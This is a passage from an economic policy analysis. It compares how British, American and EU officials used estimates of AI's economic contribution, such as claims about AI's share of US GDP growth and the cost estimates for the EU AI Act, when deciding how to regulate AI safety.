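Reynolds's argument is worth taking seriously because Britain depends on foreign models. In the IMF's model of the British economy, a 25 percent markup on foreign AI removes most of the five-year gain in output. Losing the best models altogether could be worse. Constantin says officials also worry that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a regulator.

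However, there is some evidence on how developers respond to regulation. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Smith presents this as proof that regulation already slows access. But the EU's rate is four percentage points higher than Britain's, even though the EU has a binding AI law and Britain has none aimed at frontier models.

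The comparison isn't conclusive. The EU is a much bigger market, so companies have more reason to accept its rules, and a count of releases gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model. A British law could also be stricter than the EU's. Still, the comparison suggests that a law would be more likely to delay some releases, which would do far less harm than the loss of access Reynolds described. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, thinks Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

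### The case that growth displaced safety

Critics can point out that Labour promised binding rules for a few powerful companies, then adopted a plan centred on adoption and growth, told regulators to help, renamed the safety institute and let the bill disappear. In early 2026, Parliament's human rights committee asked Narayan whether the Action Plan favours innovation over regulation. Lord Holmes, who introduced a private bill in the House of Lords to regulate AI in 2023, argues in *The case for an AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) that the government's enthusiasm for AI is a reason to legislate. If the prime minister believes AI is the "defining opportunity of our generation", Holmes asks, "What greater reason for an AI Bill by his own assessment?"

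Ministers also gave the critics material by talking about AI's benefits in debates about its safety. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), Baroness Lloyd opens the government's reply to a debate on superintelligence with AI's potential for science, public services and growth. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), the minister responds to a safety debate by listing AI growth zones. The second example is weaker evidence for the critics, because the minister was replying to an opposition MP who had asked about growth.

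If growth figures displaced the law, one would expect to find them where ministers explained their decisions about safety. They mostly turn up elsewhere:

| Document | Figure for AI's economic size or value | Point it supported |
|---|---|---|
| White paper press release, March 2023 | £3.7bn | The industry is thriving |
| Impact assessment, March 2023 | £63bn in 2020, £387bn by 2040 | Clearer regulation would help |
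| Consultation response, February 2024 | $1 trillion by 2035 | AI is a great opportunity |
| Action Plan, January 2025 | £400bn by 2030 | Businesses should adopt AI |
| Narayan's statement on AI risks, October 2026 | None | – |
| MPs' report, November 2026 | £38bn a year, £400bn after ten years | Britain needs safeguards |
| Burnham's announcement, November 2026 | None | – |

The absence of a figure proves little by itself, since ministers can have a number in mind without quoting it. But the MPs used £400 billion to argue for new laws, while Clifford used it to argue for adoption, which shows how loosely such figures are tied to any policy. The MPs took the top of the OECD's range, 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, and applied it to current GDP. That gives £38 billion in the first year and about £400 billion after ten. The report Google commissioned reached the same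 number by another method, for a date about six years earlier.

### The reply that safety helps adoption

The government denies that it has to choose between AI's economic benefits and safety. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan told the human rights committee that Britain would take the opportunity AI offers only if people trusted and adopted the technology. MPs on the business committee use the same argument to support legislation.

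The claim is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's own numbers. In 2023 officials estimated that the extra demand from greater trust would be worth about £4 million a year under their preferred option. The government's central forecast is now that AI adoption will bring a gain of £120 billion in 2030. If better safety rules raised that gain by 1 percent, they would be worth £1.2 billion a year, nearly 300 times the 2023 estimate and more than the yearly cost officials expected from binding rules. Nobody has shown that rules would have this effect, but a minister who believes that adoption depends on trust has a reason to redo the 2023 calculation before ruling out a law.

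The budget is better evidence that the government still supported AI safety while pushing for growth. The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. Burnham's office counts £500 million from the 2026 Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Even after inflation, that is more than officials expected their preferred regulations to cost government and business over ten years. Not all of it is for AI safety as the manifesto meant it, and the announcement gives no separate amount for the institute.

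The institute has also kept working. Narayan told Parliament in October that it had more than 100 technical specialists and was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Constantin reports that the institute found two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. The government would be unlikely to fund research with such uncomfortable results if it were indifferent to safety.

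The institute has money and expertise but no power over companies. Narayan told Parliament that officials had spent several weeks working with the AI companies and the American government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models. A developer that disliked the institute's findings could withhold its next model and, under current law, still release it in Britain.

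## The United States: AI spending as a share of growth

In May 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Donald Trump's AI adviser until March, wrote that AI was "already 75% of GDP growth" in the first quarter. He added that stopping progress in AI would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". His figure is far too high, even though it uses official data and, unlike the British forecasts, describes growth that has already happened.

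### Where the 75 percent comes from

The BEA calculates GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

It then calculates how many percentage points each kind of spending contributed to growth, which is roughly the category's share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. A small category can account for half of a country's growth if it grows fast enough. For example, if businesses' technology spending is 4 percent of GDP and grows by 25 percent, it contributes 1 point, while the other 96 percent of the economy contributes 0.96 points if it grows by 1 percent.

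Bove (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, reports that the US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.0 percent in the first quarter of 2026, meaning it would grow 2.0 percent in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace. Investment in information processing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points, or 76 percent of the growth, which is presumably how Sacks arrived at his figure.

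The positive shares of growth can add up to more than 100 percent because other contributions are negative. In the same quarter, consumer spending contributed 1.08 points and business investment 1.48, together 128 percent of growth, while the rest of the economy, including trade, subtracted 0.56 points. Someone could accurately report that consumers accounted for 54 percent of growth and technology for 76 percent, and a reader who knew only one of these figures would misjudge the other.

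### Technology spending that isn't AI

Sacks's categories cover much more than AI. The ING economist Knightley points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth* that information processing equipment includes medical instruments, photocopiers and printers. Software includes payroll systems and the development costs of computer games as well as AI models, and research includes drug trials. The categories also leave out data centre buildings, which clearly belong to the AI boom, because the BEA counts them as structures.

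Analysts can narrow the categories, but not enough to isolate AI spending. Knightley prefers to count computers, related equipment and software. This measure still includes ordinary office computers, and he assumes that most of its recent increase is due to AI.

Another approach is to project the pre-2023 trend and count only spending above it. Suppose software is 2 percent of GDP and its annual growth has risen from 7 percent to 10 percent. It now contributes 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth, but the old trend would have contributed 0.14, leaving 0.06 for AI. The federal economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) mention this method in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* but warn that it becomes less reliable with time. By 2026, nobody can be sure what software spending would have been without ChatGPT.

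### Subtracting the imports

The larger problem is that Sacks compared total spending on equipment, much of it imported, with growth in American production. The BEA subtracts imports when it calculates GDP, but dividing the investment figure alone by GDP growth counts Taiwanese servers as American production.

Soto and colleagues work at the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the US central bank, though they publish the note as their own views. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, leaving out research. Then they subtract the effect of net imports of computers and parts. Their results, as Axios reports in *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, were as follows:

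| Percentage points of growth, annual rate | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related spending | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| AI's contribution after imports | 0.14 | 0.73 |

The 1.18 is the sum of the two numbers below it, with the sign of the imports reversed. By then the BEA had revised first-quarter growth to 2.1 percent. AI's contribution of 0.73 points was therefore about 35 percent of growth, less than half the share Sacks claimed.

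The jump from 0.14 to 0.73 in one quarter may partly reflect timing. Suppose companies import $10 billion of servers in December and install them in February. The official accounts count the servers as inventories over the new year, so a rise in inventories offsets the December imports, and GDP is unaffected in both quarters. Soto and colleagues don't include inventories, so their method would show AI subtracting $10 billion in the fourth quarter and adding $10 billion in the first. Averaging the two quarters, which gives about 0.44 points, is safer than using either alone.

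Their import correction also has a weak step. American trade data don't show how many imported computers went to businesses and how many to households, so they scale the imports down using a ratio:

weight = imports of capital goods ÷ (imports of capital goods + imports of consumer goods)

Capital goods are things businesses use to produce other things, such as machinery. If the country imports $90 billion of capital goods and $60 billion of consumer goods, the weight is 0.6, and the method counts 60 percent of the drag from imported computers. But the $60 billion covers nearly all consumer goods, including toys and clothes, which have nothing to do with who buys servers. If 90 percent of the imported computers went to businesses, the drag in the first quarter would be 0.68 points instead of 0.45, and AI's contribution would be about 0.5 points.

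Soto and colleagues leave out other imports altogether. Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed found that AI-related products made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025, up from 15 percent in 2023, according to Axios. About half were computer hardware, and the rest included cooling systems and electrical equipment, some of which presumably ends up in the data centres and power facilities that Soto and colleagues count as investment. They also leave out networking equipment, most of which would raise the spending total, so not all the omissions push the estimate up.

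After imported computers are subtracted, much of what remains is software, the category where AI is hardest to separate from everything else. The import correction therefore fixes one error but makes the estimate more sensitive to non-AI software being counted as AI. If software contributed 0.5 points in the first quarter, for example, and half of that had nothing to do with AI, the estimate would fall from 0.73 to 0.48.

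### Growth figures that keep changing

The BEA has revised its estimate of first-quarter growth several times since Sacks wrote. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* reports the Fed economists' estimate as 0.63 percentage points of 1.6 percent growth, while Axios reports 0.73 points of 2.1 percent. The two reports probably use different releases of the same data. In September the BEA raised its estimate of growth for the quarter again, to 2.5 percent, in *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

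If AI spending's contribution to growth stayed at Sacks's 1.52 percentage points, its share of growth would change from his 76 percent to 95 percent with growth at 1.6 percent, 72 percent at 2.1 percent, and 61 percent at 2.5 percent. These figures show how much the share can change for reasons unrelated to AI. They are not corrected estimates, because the revisions will have changed the 1.52 points as well.

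The effect is worst when growth is close to zero, the same problem that produced Feryal Clark's "150 times faster" in Britain. The economy grew by 0.2 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to revised data charted by Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The 0.75 points of AI-related spending would be 375 percent of that growth. Even the small net contribution of 0.14 points would be 70 percent, which makes the economy sound dependent on AI. Percentage points are a better unit because AI's figure doesn't jump when the rest of the economy has a bad quarter.

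### Why estimates for 2025 run from zero to 92 percent

The best-known estimate for 2025 came from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of GDP in the first half of the year but 92 percent of GDP growth. Without these categories, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent (Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

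Furman's 92 percent figure does not subtract imports, and it covers the first half of 2025, when growth was slow. Growth was about 1.6 percent in the official data at the time, so 92 percent of it was about 1.5 percentage points. In the revised data that Brown charts, growth was 0.1 percent in the first quarter and 4 percent in the second, an average of about 2 percent. The same 1.5 points would be just under 75 percent of that average.

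*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives a lower figure. It covers investment in hardware, software, research and data centres. Gizmodo's *AI Added 'Basically Zero' to US Economic Growth Last Year* reports the result as 39 percent of growth in the third quarter of 2025.

The 39 percent figure probably covers "the first nine months of 2025", the period given in the St. Louis Fed's summary of the analysis. Growth averaged about 2.5 percent over those nine months, and 39 percent of that is roughly 1 point, which is much more plausible than the share implied for the third quarter alone. The economy grew by 4.3 percent that quarter, according to the estimate available at the time, and 39 percent of that is 1.7 points. That can hardly be right, because information processing equipment contributed only 0.16 points in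 the BEA data reported by the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Software, research and data centres would have had to contribute the other 1.5 points, as much as Furman found for equipment and software together during the boom in the first half.

Rubinton and Patro counted more kinds of spending than Furman but got a smaller share, mostly because they included an extra quarter. Growth was much faster in that third quarter and equipment spending had slowed, so the share fell even though the boom had not ended.

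By contrast, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to American growth in 2025. He argued that much of the spending adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea. His colleague Joseph Briggs thought the popular account was so intuitive that people felt little need to examine it. Gizmodo's article quotes both.

Furman reported investment, and Hatzius reported what was left after subtracting imports, so their figures differ even though they do not disagree about how much companies spent. Hatzius's figure is the right measure of how much AI raised American output, while Furman's is useful for seeing where companies are putting their money.

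Estimates still differ after subtracting imports. In the Econbrowser post *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), economist Menzie Chinn compares investment in information equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. He finds that the two roughly cancel out, except in the second quarter of 2026. Knightley also subtracts imports, but the remainder is still about a third of growth.

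Knightley helpfully runs his data three ways, comparing the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter a year earlier:

| What Knightley counts as AI investment | Share of growth, second quarter of 2026 | Average of the past four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All information processing equipment, software and data centres | 50% | 47% |
| Computers, related equipment and software | 44% | 43% |
| The same, minus net imports of computers and semiconductors | 36% | 37% |

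Imports make less difference in Knightley's account than in Hatzius's, and one reason may be how Knightley adjusts for inflation. For investment, he uses the BEA's inflation-adjusted figures. Chip prices had surged, so he adjusts imports with a price index for electronic components. Accounting for the surge makes sense, but the index measures what American producers charge, while most of the imports come from Asia. If the index rose faster than the prices of the servers companies actually imported, he has subtracted too little for imports.

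Here are the main estimates side by side:

| Estimate | Period | Imports subtracted? | AI's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | Probably the first nine months of 2025 | No | 39% |
| Hatzius | 2025 | Yes | "Basically zero" |
| Sacks | First quarter of 2026 | No | 75% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 35% |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | Yes | 36% |

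AI investment appears to have added little to American output in 2025 and noticeably more in the first half of 2026, perhaps half to three quarters of a percentage point of annual growth. None of the estimates that subtract imports puts AI's share of growth near 75 percent.

### What the official figures may miss

GDP may understate AI's contribution. In September 2025, three Goldman Sachs economists estimated that AI had raised "true GDP" by $160 billion since 2022, of which official GDP captured only $45 billion. They started with the revenue of companies supplying AI infrastructure, then removed price increases, equipment that companies made and sold abroad, and imported inputs (Lichtenberg 2025, *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*).

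They say the gap exists because the BEA treats some AI hardware as an intermediate input, which enters GDP only as part of a final product. The final product's price includes the hardware, so this treatment makes GDP too low only if the final product isn't recorded. Suppose a cloud company buys $1 million of American-made chips and builds its own servers with them. The servers are an investment, but if statisticians record the chips as an input and don't record the finished servers, GDP leaves out the $1 million.

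How often this happens is hard to know from outside, but the correction is modest even if Goldman's economists are right. The $160 billion equals about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, compared with 0.1 in the official data. Over the same period, American companies' annual spending on AI infrastructure rose by $400 billion. So even by Goldman's higher estimate, most of the added spending did not increase American output.

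AI also affects growth through the stock market. Since ChatGPT's release, American households' financial assets have risen from $109 trillion to $142 trillion, and people who feel richer tend to spend more. Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, which gives $500 billion of additional spending since late 2022, or about $144 billion a year (0.44 percent of GDP).

This figure may be too high or too low. It attributes the whole rise in household wealth to AI, although share prices usually rise over three and a half years anyway. But economists normally estimate spending out of wealth per year, and if the 1.5 cents is an annual rate, the extra spending would by now be close to $500 billion a year, not $500 billion in total. Chinn cites a study by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of the growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. He calculates that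 if household wealth stopped growing in 2026, GDP growth would be about two thirds of a percentage point lower.

None of these estimates includes gains from using AI. Soto and colleagues looked for such gains by comparing productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the highly exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the pattern across the three groups had stayed roughly the same over time. If AI were already making American workers much more productive, one would expect the highly exposed industries to be increasing their lead.

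### The latest quarter

The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November. The first estimate, a month earlier, was 3.4 percent. Brown attributes the revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI and software.

In that first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a 37.4 percent rate and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026). Imports of computer chips also surged. James Hamilton, Chinn's co-author at Econbrowser, concluded in *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was still making a big contribution, but a smaller one after subtracting imports. The largest change from the previous quarter came from inventories.

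AI's share may well have fallen in this quarter even though AI investment was booming. The 1.52 percentage points behind Sacks's claim would be only 35 percent of 4.3 percent growth, before subtracting any imports. If AI deserves protection because of its share of growth, it deserves less when consumers spend more on cars and furniture, because that spending lowers AI's share.

### What would happen if AI investment stopped

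Sacks had made a more careful version of his argument in November 2025, while he was still at the White House. He wrote that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Asianet Newsable reports that he cited a Wall Street Journal article attributing nearly half of GDP in the first half of the year to AI-related investment. That figure presumably refers to GDP growth, since all information processing equipment and software came to only 4 percent of GDP.

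Some readers thought Sacks was starting to make the case for a government bailout of AI companies, which he denied the next day. His remark was therefore mainly a warning about a financial collapse, not about safety rules, and that warning is reasonable.

The effect on growth depends on whether AI investment levels off or falls. If it levels off, even at a high level, it adds nothing to growth, because growth measures change. In the first quarter of 2026, that would have lowered growth from 2.1 percent to about 1.4 percent. A fall in investment would lower growth further. If the technology spending that made up 4 percent of GDP dropped by a quarter, spending would fall by 1 percent of GDP. If half of that was spent on imports, American output would fall by 0.5 percent, leaving growth at about 0.9 percent. Subtracting Chinn's two thirds of a point for household wealth that stops rising leaves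 about 0.2 percent. A deeper fall in investment or a stock market crash could easily turn that into a recession.

But this calculation assumes that nothing would have replaced the lost investment. Furman thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth elsewhere might have made up about half of what AI contributed. Growth in early 2025 would then have been closer to 0.9 percent than to 0.1 percent.

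The data show signs of this crowding out. Knightley finds that other business investment fell year on year for six consecutive quarters up to early 2026, and Rainey reports that data centres were squeezing out home building. Both also have other causes, such as high mortgage rates.

Sacks's statement of May 2026 goes well beyond his warning about a recession. "Stopping progress in AI" could mean a ban on developing more capable models, but companies would still need data centres to run existing ones. They might build fewer, since investors are partly paying for models that don't exist yet. Economic activity outside AI investment would still continue, and it accounts for most growth once imports are subtracted.

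Most proposed safety rules would not stop progress anyway. Take a rule that delays 2 percent of technology investment by a year:

1. Technology investment is about 4 percent of GDP, so the delayed spending is 0.08 percent of GDP.
2. If half would have gone on imports, the loss of American output is 0.04 percent.
3. If other activity replaces half of that, as Furman suggests, the loss is 0.02 percent.

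In an economy of about $32 trillion, this is roughly $6 billion, and companies would make up some of it the following year. The cost could be higher if the delay also slowed the spread of useful AI, and the 2 percent is only an assumption. Still, Congress could weigh the $6 billion against the harm a rule would prevent. It couldn't use the 75 percent share of growth this way, because no rule under discussion would remove that share.

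### The figures in Washington

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's main policy document on AI, on 23 July 2025, before most of these estimates existed. The BEA released its first estimate of second-quarter GDP a week later, and Furman posted his 92 percent figure in September, too late to influence the plan. The plan, which Bove credits Sacks with leading, called for faster AI development and rapid construction of infrastructure, mostly on the grounds of competition with other countries. It compared AI to an industrial revolution but didn't estimate AI's share of growth. It also proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules.

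The plan did support some safety work. It recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research into how AI systems work internally. On economics, it mostly recommended gathering better evidence by having federal statistical agencies study AI's effect on jobs.

Economic growth became a more prominent argument in the dispute over state AI laws. Gizmodo reports that in November 2025 Trump wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the "HOTTEST" in the world, and that overregulation by the states threatened "this Growth Engine". He wanted a single federal standard to replace 50 sets of state rules.

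On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. In the order Trump credited his policies with "trillions of dollars" of investment, but he did not cite Furman's figure or any other estimate of AI's share of growth. He argued that complying with 50 state regimes was a burden, particularly for start-ups, that state laws introduced ideological bias into AI models, and that states were regulating beyond their borders.

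Given the timing, the growth figures may have encouraged Trump to sign, but his allies had wanted to block state AI laws well before the figures came out. House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws in May 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Trump's post therefore reads like a new argument for a policy he already favoured.

The claim that 50 sets of rules burden companies is also separate from the claim about AI's share of growth. Comparing the costs of companies that face several state laws with those of companies that face one would test it. A large difference would support a federal standard whether AI investment contributed 92 percent of growth or none, but it would not show whether that standard should be strict or lenient.

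The White House Council of Economic Advisers, a small group of economists who advise the president, published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* in January 2026. The title refers to the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. The Council gathered data on AI investment, performance and adoption, along with a wide range of GDP forecasts, to examine whether AI could cause a similar split. The report appeared six weeks after the order on state laws, too late to inform that decision, though it could have been used to support it afterwards.

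Sacks himself is the clearest case of someone using growth to argue against slowing AI. According to Bove, he told technology executives and members of Congress at a meeting towards the end of his time in office that AI was a cornerstone of the economy. He attacked efforts to slow its development for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". The argument may not have changed any minds, since many of the lawmakers had probably made up theirs already.

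Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different account of what was driving growth. According to Bove, he spent months promising a "blockbuster" year driven by manufacturing investment and new jobs. This disagreement suggests that the administration had not settled on AI's share of growth as a basis for policy.

Trade policy is more consistent with the economic figures than AI policy is. Axios reports that the administration has largely shielded many of the AI industry's imported inputs from its broad tariffs. A tariff on servers would directly raise the cost of American data centres, so an official can estimate its effect from import data. The exemption also sustains the imports that make AI's contribution to GDP much smaller than Sacks claimed.

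Trump was still pointing to growth in October 2026. Rainey reports that on the day the BEA published its first estimate for the third quarter, Trump told journalists that the country was doing "unbelievably well".

Three bills to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in December 2026. Supporters could cite the third quarter's 4.3 percent growth as evidence that the industry can afford safety rules, while opponents could cite it as growth that the rules might endanger.

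## The European Union: the cost of the AI Act and the savings from delaying it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, it expected businesses to spend €100 million to €500 million on compliance in 2025, plus about €100 million on outside checks. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying and loosening parts of the Act, which it estimated would save €297 million to €433 million. This second estimate is probably yearly. If so, a few amendments would save almost as much each year as the Commission had expected the main requirements to cost in 2025.

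Both estimates mostly cover high-risk AI systems, which include those used for purposes such as hiring, grading students or running power grids, and AI that keeps products such as medical devices safe. A company that sells one must use suitable training data, keep records, tell customers how the system works, let people oversee it, and make it accurate and robust. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models only after 2021, so the first estimate leaves out the part of the Act that matters most for catastrophic risks.

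### Pricing a requirement by the minute

The Commission paid CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone for the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021). The study used the Standard Cost Model, a common method for estimating administrative costs. It listed the tasks each requirement involves, estimated the minutes each task takes, multiplied that time by a labour cost of €32 an hour, and then added the cost of purchases and extra staff.

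Telling customers about a system, for example, takes 6,800 minutes. That includes 7 minutes to give the company's name and contact details, 1,505 minutes to describe risks to safety and fundamental rights, and 1,800 minutes to answer questions. At €32 an hour, the total is €3,627.

| Requirement | Staff time | Extra staff and purchases | Total | In the Commission's overall estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
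| Training data | €2,763 | – | €2,763 | Yes |
| Record-keeping | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 | Yes |
| Information for customers | €3,627 | – | €3,627 | Yes |
| Human oversight | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 | No |
| Accuracy and robustness | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 | No |
| All five | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 | |

Renda and colleagues assume that a typical AI system costs €170,000 to develop, so €29,277 is an overhead of 17.22 percent, which is the "17 percent" cited in the later dispute.

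The wage of €32 an hour is probably too low. Most of the experts at a workshop told the researchers that it did not reflect what AI specialists earn. Doubling it, including for the extra staff, would raise the total to about €53,000, or 31 percent of the system's cost.

The €170,000 is a round number based on prices that a few software and marketing firms quote online. Renda and colleagues say the exact value doesn't matter because they asked experts to judge compliance costs relative to it. But some compliance tasks take the same time whether a system cost €17,000 or €1.7 million, such as writing down a contact address, which takes seven minutes. Their method raises compliance costs in proportion to the system's cost, to about €2,900 for the cheaper system and about €293,000 for the more expensive one, so it probably understates the burden on makers of small systems and overstates it for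 makers of large ones.

### From one system to the whole economy

To get a total for the EU, the researchers divided a forecast of AI spending by €170,000, which gives a number of typical systems, and multiplied by the cost per system:

total cost = (AI spending ÷ €170,000) × €29,277

The forecasts come from two market research firms. If the EU makes up 22 percent of the world market, one implies that it would spend €66 billion on AI in 2025 and the other €32 billion. The OECD's later estimate for 2023 covers more, including specialists' pay, and is eight times the €32 billion that the higher forecast implies for that year. Applying a 17 percent overhead to the OECD's figure would therefore make the law's estimated cost eight times as high.

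The researchers then reduced their cost estimate in two ways. First, because many companies already do some of what the law requires, they cut costs by up to half, depending on how heavily each industry uses data. The average cut reaches 36 percent by 2025. Second, they assumed that only 10 percent of AI is high-risk. The limit of one half on the first cut is also an assumption. After both reductions, the estimated cost of compliance in the EU is €347 million to €726 million in 2025.

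Commission officials started from the same study and reached a lower range:

1. They kept only the first three requirements, which cost €10,780 per system.
2. They cut this by about a third for things companies do anyway, leaving €6,000 to €7,000.
3. They called this 4 to 5 percent of €170,000, although it is really 3.5 to 4.1 percent, and applied it to AI spending of €65 billion. That gives about €3 billion if the law covered all AI.
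4. They assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI is high-risk. The result is €150 million to €450 million, which they published as €100 million to €500 million.

The two requirements they dropped account for 63 percent of the study's cost per system. They dropped accuracy and robustness on the grounds that any competent company tests whether its product works. That is reasonable, but the study's figure includes €5,000 of security testing that a small developer might otherwise skip.

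Officials had a weaker reason for leaving human oversight out of the total cost. They argued that the company using the system pays for it, not the supplier, but it is still a cost of the law. They estimated it at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each company using a system. If spending were €65 billion and 10 percent of it went to high-risk systems, the EU would gain about 38,000 such systems a year. With one user each, overseeing one year's new systems would cost €190 million to €310 million, and that cost would recur each year they stayed in use.

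### Benefits without a price

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks the quality of impact assessments before they are published. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the Board rejected the first draft of the AI Act's assessment in December 2020, partly because it did not show how large the costs were for the AI the law would regulate. The Board approved a second draft but said officials still had not clearly justified the costs or given their sources. It also asked them to explain where and why their figures differed from those in the supporting study.

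Officials gave no figures for the benefits. In the summary attached to the opinion, they listed "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable" and explained that the economic value of avoiding a violation of someone's rights cannot be calculated. They thought the value of greater trust in AI could be calculated in principle, with far more data or many assumptions.

British officials faced the same difficulty in 2023, and they calculated that every form of regulation would be worse than doing nothing. The Commission avoided this result by not calculating a net value. It rated four options (a voluntary label, separate laws for particular uses, rules for high-risk AI, and rules for all AI) on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence with other policies and proportionality. It preferred rules for high-risk AI, with voluntary codes for the rest. Rules for all AI would have cost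 about €3 billion in 2025, plus €1 billion to €3 billion for checks, and the Commission thought they would burden many harmless products.

This approach gives safety and rights some weight, but it makes the conclusion hard to test. Officials estimated that the preferred option would cost up to €600 million a year, or about €1.30 per person in the EU. They could have asked whether the rules were likely to prevent at least that much harm. Research published by the UK government criticises the supporting study for calculating only compliance costs.

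The European Parliament's research service had estimated that a common EU framework for AI ethics, compared with separate national rules, could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The GDP figure is almost 500 times the €600 million at the top of the cost range for the preferred option. Officials cited the estimate in a footnote but did not weigh it against the costs. That was probably wise, because a small change in the estimate's assumptions would change it by more than all the other amounts in the assessment.

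### How 17 percent became €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, announced that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller says the estimate starts from the Commission's own impact assessment. He also reports a yearly cost of €10.9 billion by 2025, a fall of almost 20 percent in AI investment, and costs of up to €400,000 for a small business with one high-risk product.

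The €31 billion figure is easy to reproduce. The supporting study's higher forecast puts EU spending on AI at €182 billion from 2021 to 2025, and 17.22 percent of that is €31.3 billion. The study's yearly totals add up to the same amount before the researchers account for existing practice or limit the estimate to high-risk AI.

Several of the study's authors worked at CEPS, which replied in September. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) calls the €31 billion "grossly exaggerated" for two reasons. The main requirements apply only to high-risk AI, and the full 17 percent applies only to a company that so far does nothing the law requires. Both points are right, and the first matters far more:

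| Assumptions | Compliance cost, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI, no allowance for existing practice (Mueller) | €31.3bn |
| The same, with the lower spending forecast | €13.6bn |
| 35 percent of AI, no allowance | €11.0bn |
| 10 percent of AI, no allowance | €3.1bn |
| 10 percent of AI, with the allowance (Renda and colleagues) | €2.4bn |
| The same, plus an outside assessment of every high-risk system | €4.4bn |
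| 10 percent of AI, with the allowance and the lower forecast | €1.0bn |

Mueller argued that the high-risk category was large, covering more than a third of the economy by value. But he counted whole sectors, such as education and finance, while the Act covers particular uses within them. For example, using AI to decide university admissions is high-risk, but using it to schedule lectures is not. Even if 35 percent of AI spending were high-risk, the five-year cost would be €11 billion, about a third of the headline estimate.

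The dates are wrong too. The total includes €2.7 billion for 2021, when the law was only a proposal. Negotiations lasted until 2024, and the first high-risk requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, so no company was legally required to spend any of the €31 billion in the five years it covers. Renda and colleagues were also too optimistic in assuming that the law would take effect in 2022.

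The headline losses from compliance costs and reduced investment can't both occur in full, because a company that abandons an AI project doesn't pay to make it comply. If investment fell by a fifth, compliance at the same rate would cost about €25 billion. Mueller's report, as published by ITIF (2021), lists deterred investment in start-ups among the costs that nobody can quantify, which is hard to reconcile with a press release that gives a percentage for lost investment. Tech Monitor then merged two of the numbers and reported that investment would fall "by 20%, or €10.9bn".

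### The €400,000 small business

Mueller's claims about small companies are better supported. The Act requires providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. The study estimates that a firm with 100 employees would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the system and have one product assessed, and €71,400 a year after that.

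CEPS objected that Mueller had probably just added the two figures to get €400,000, but Renda and colleagues add them too. Their study puts the cost of setting up and maintaining a system and having one product examined at €264,400 to €401,450, and Mueller reported the top of that range.

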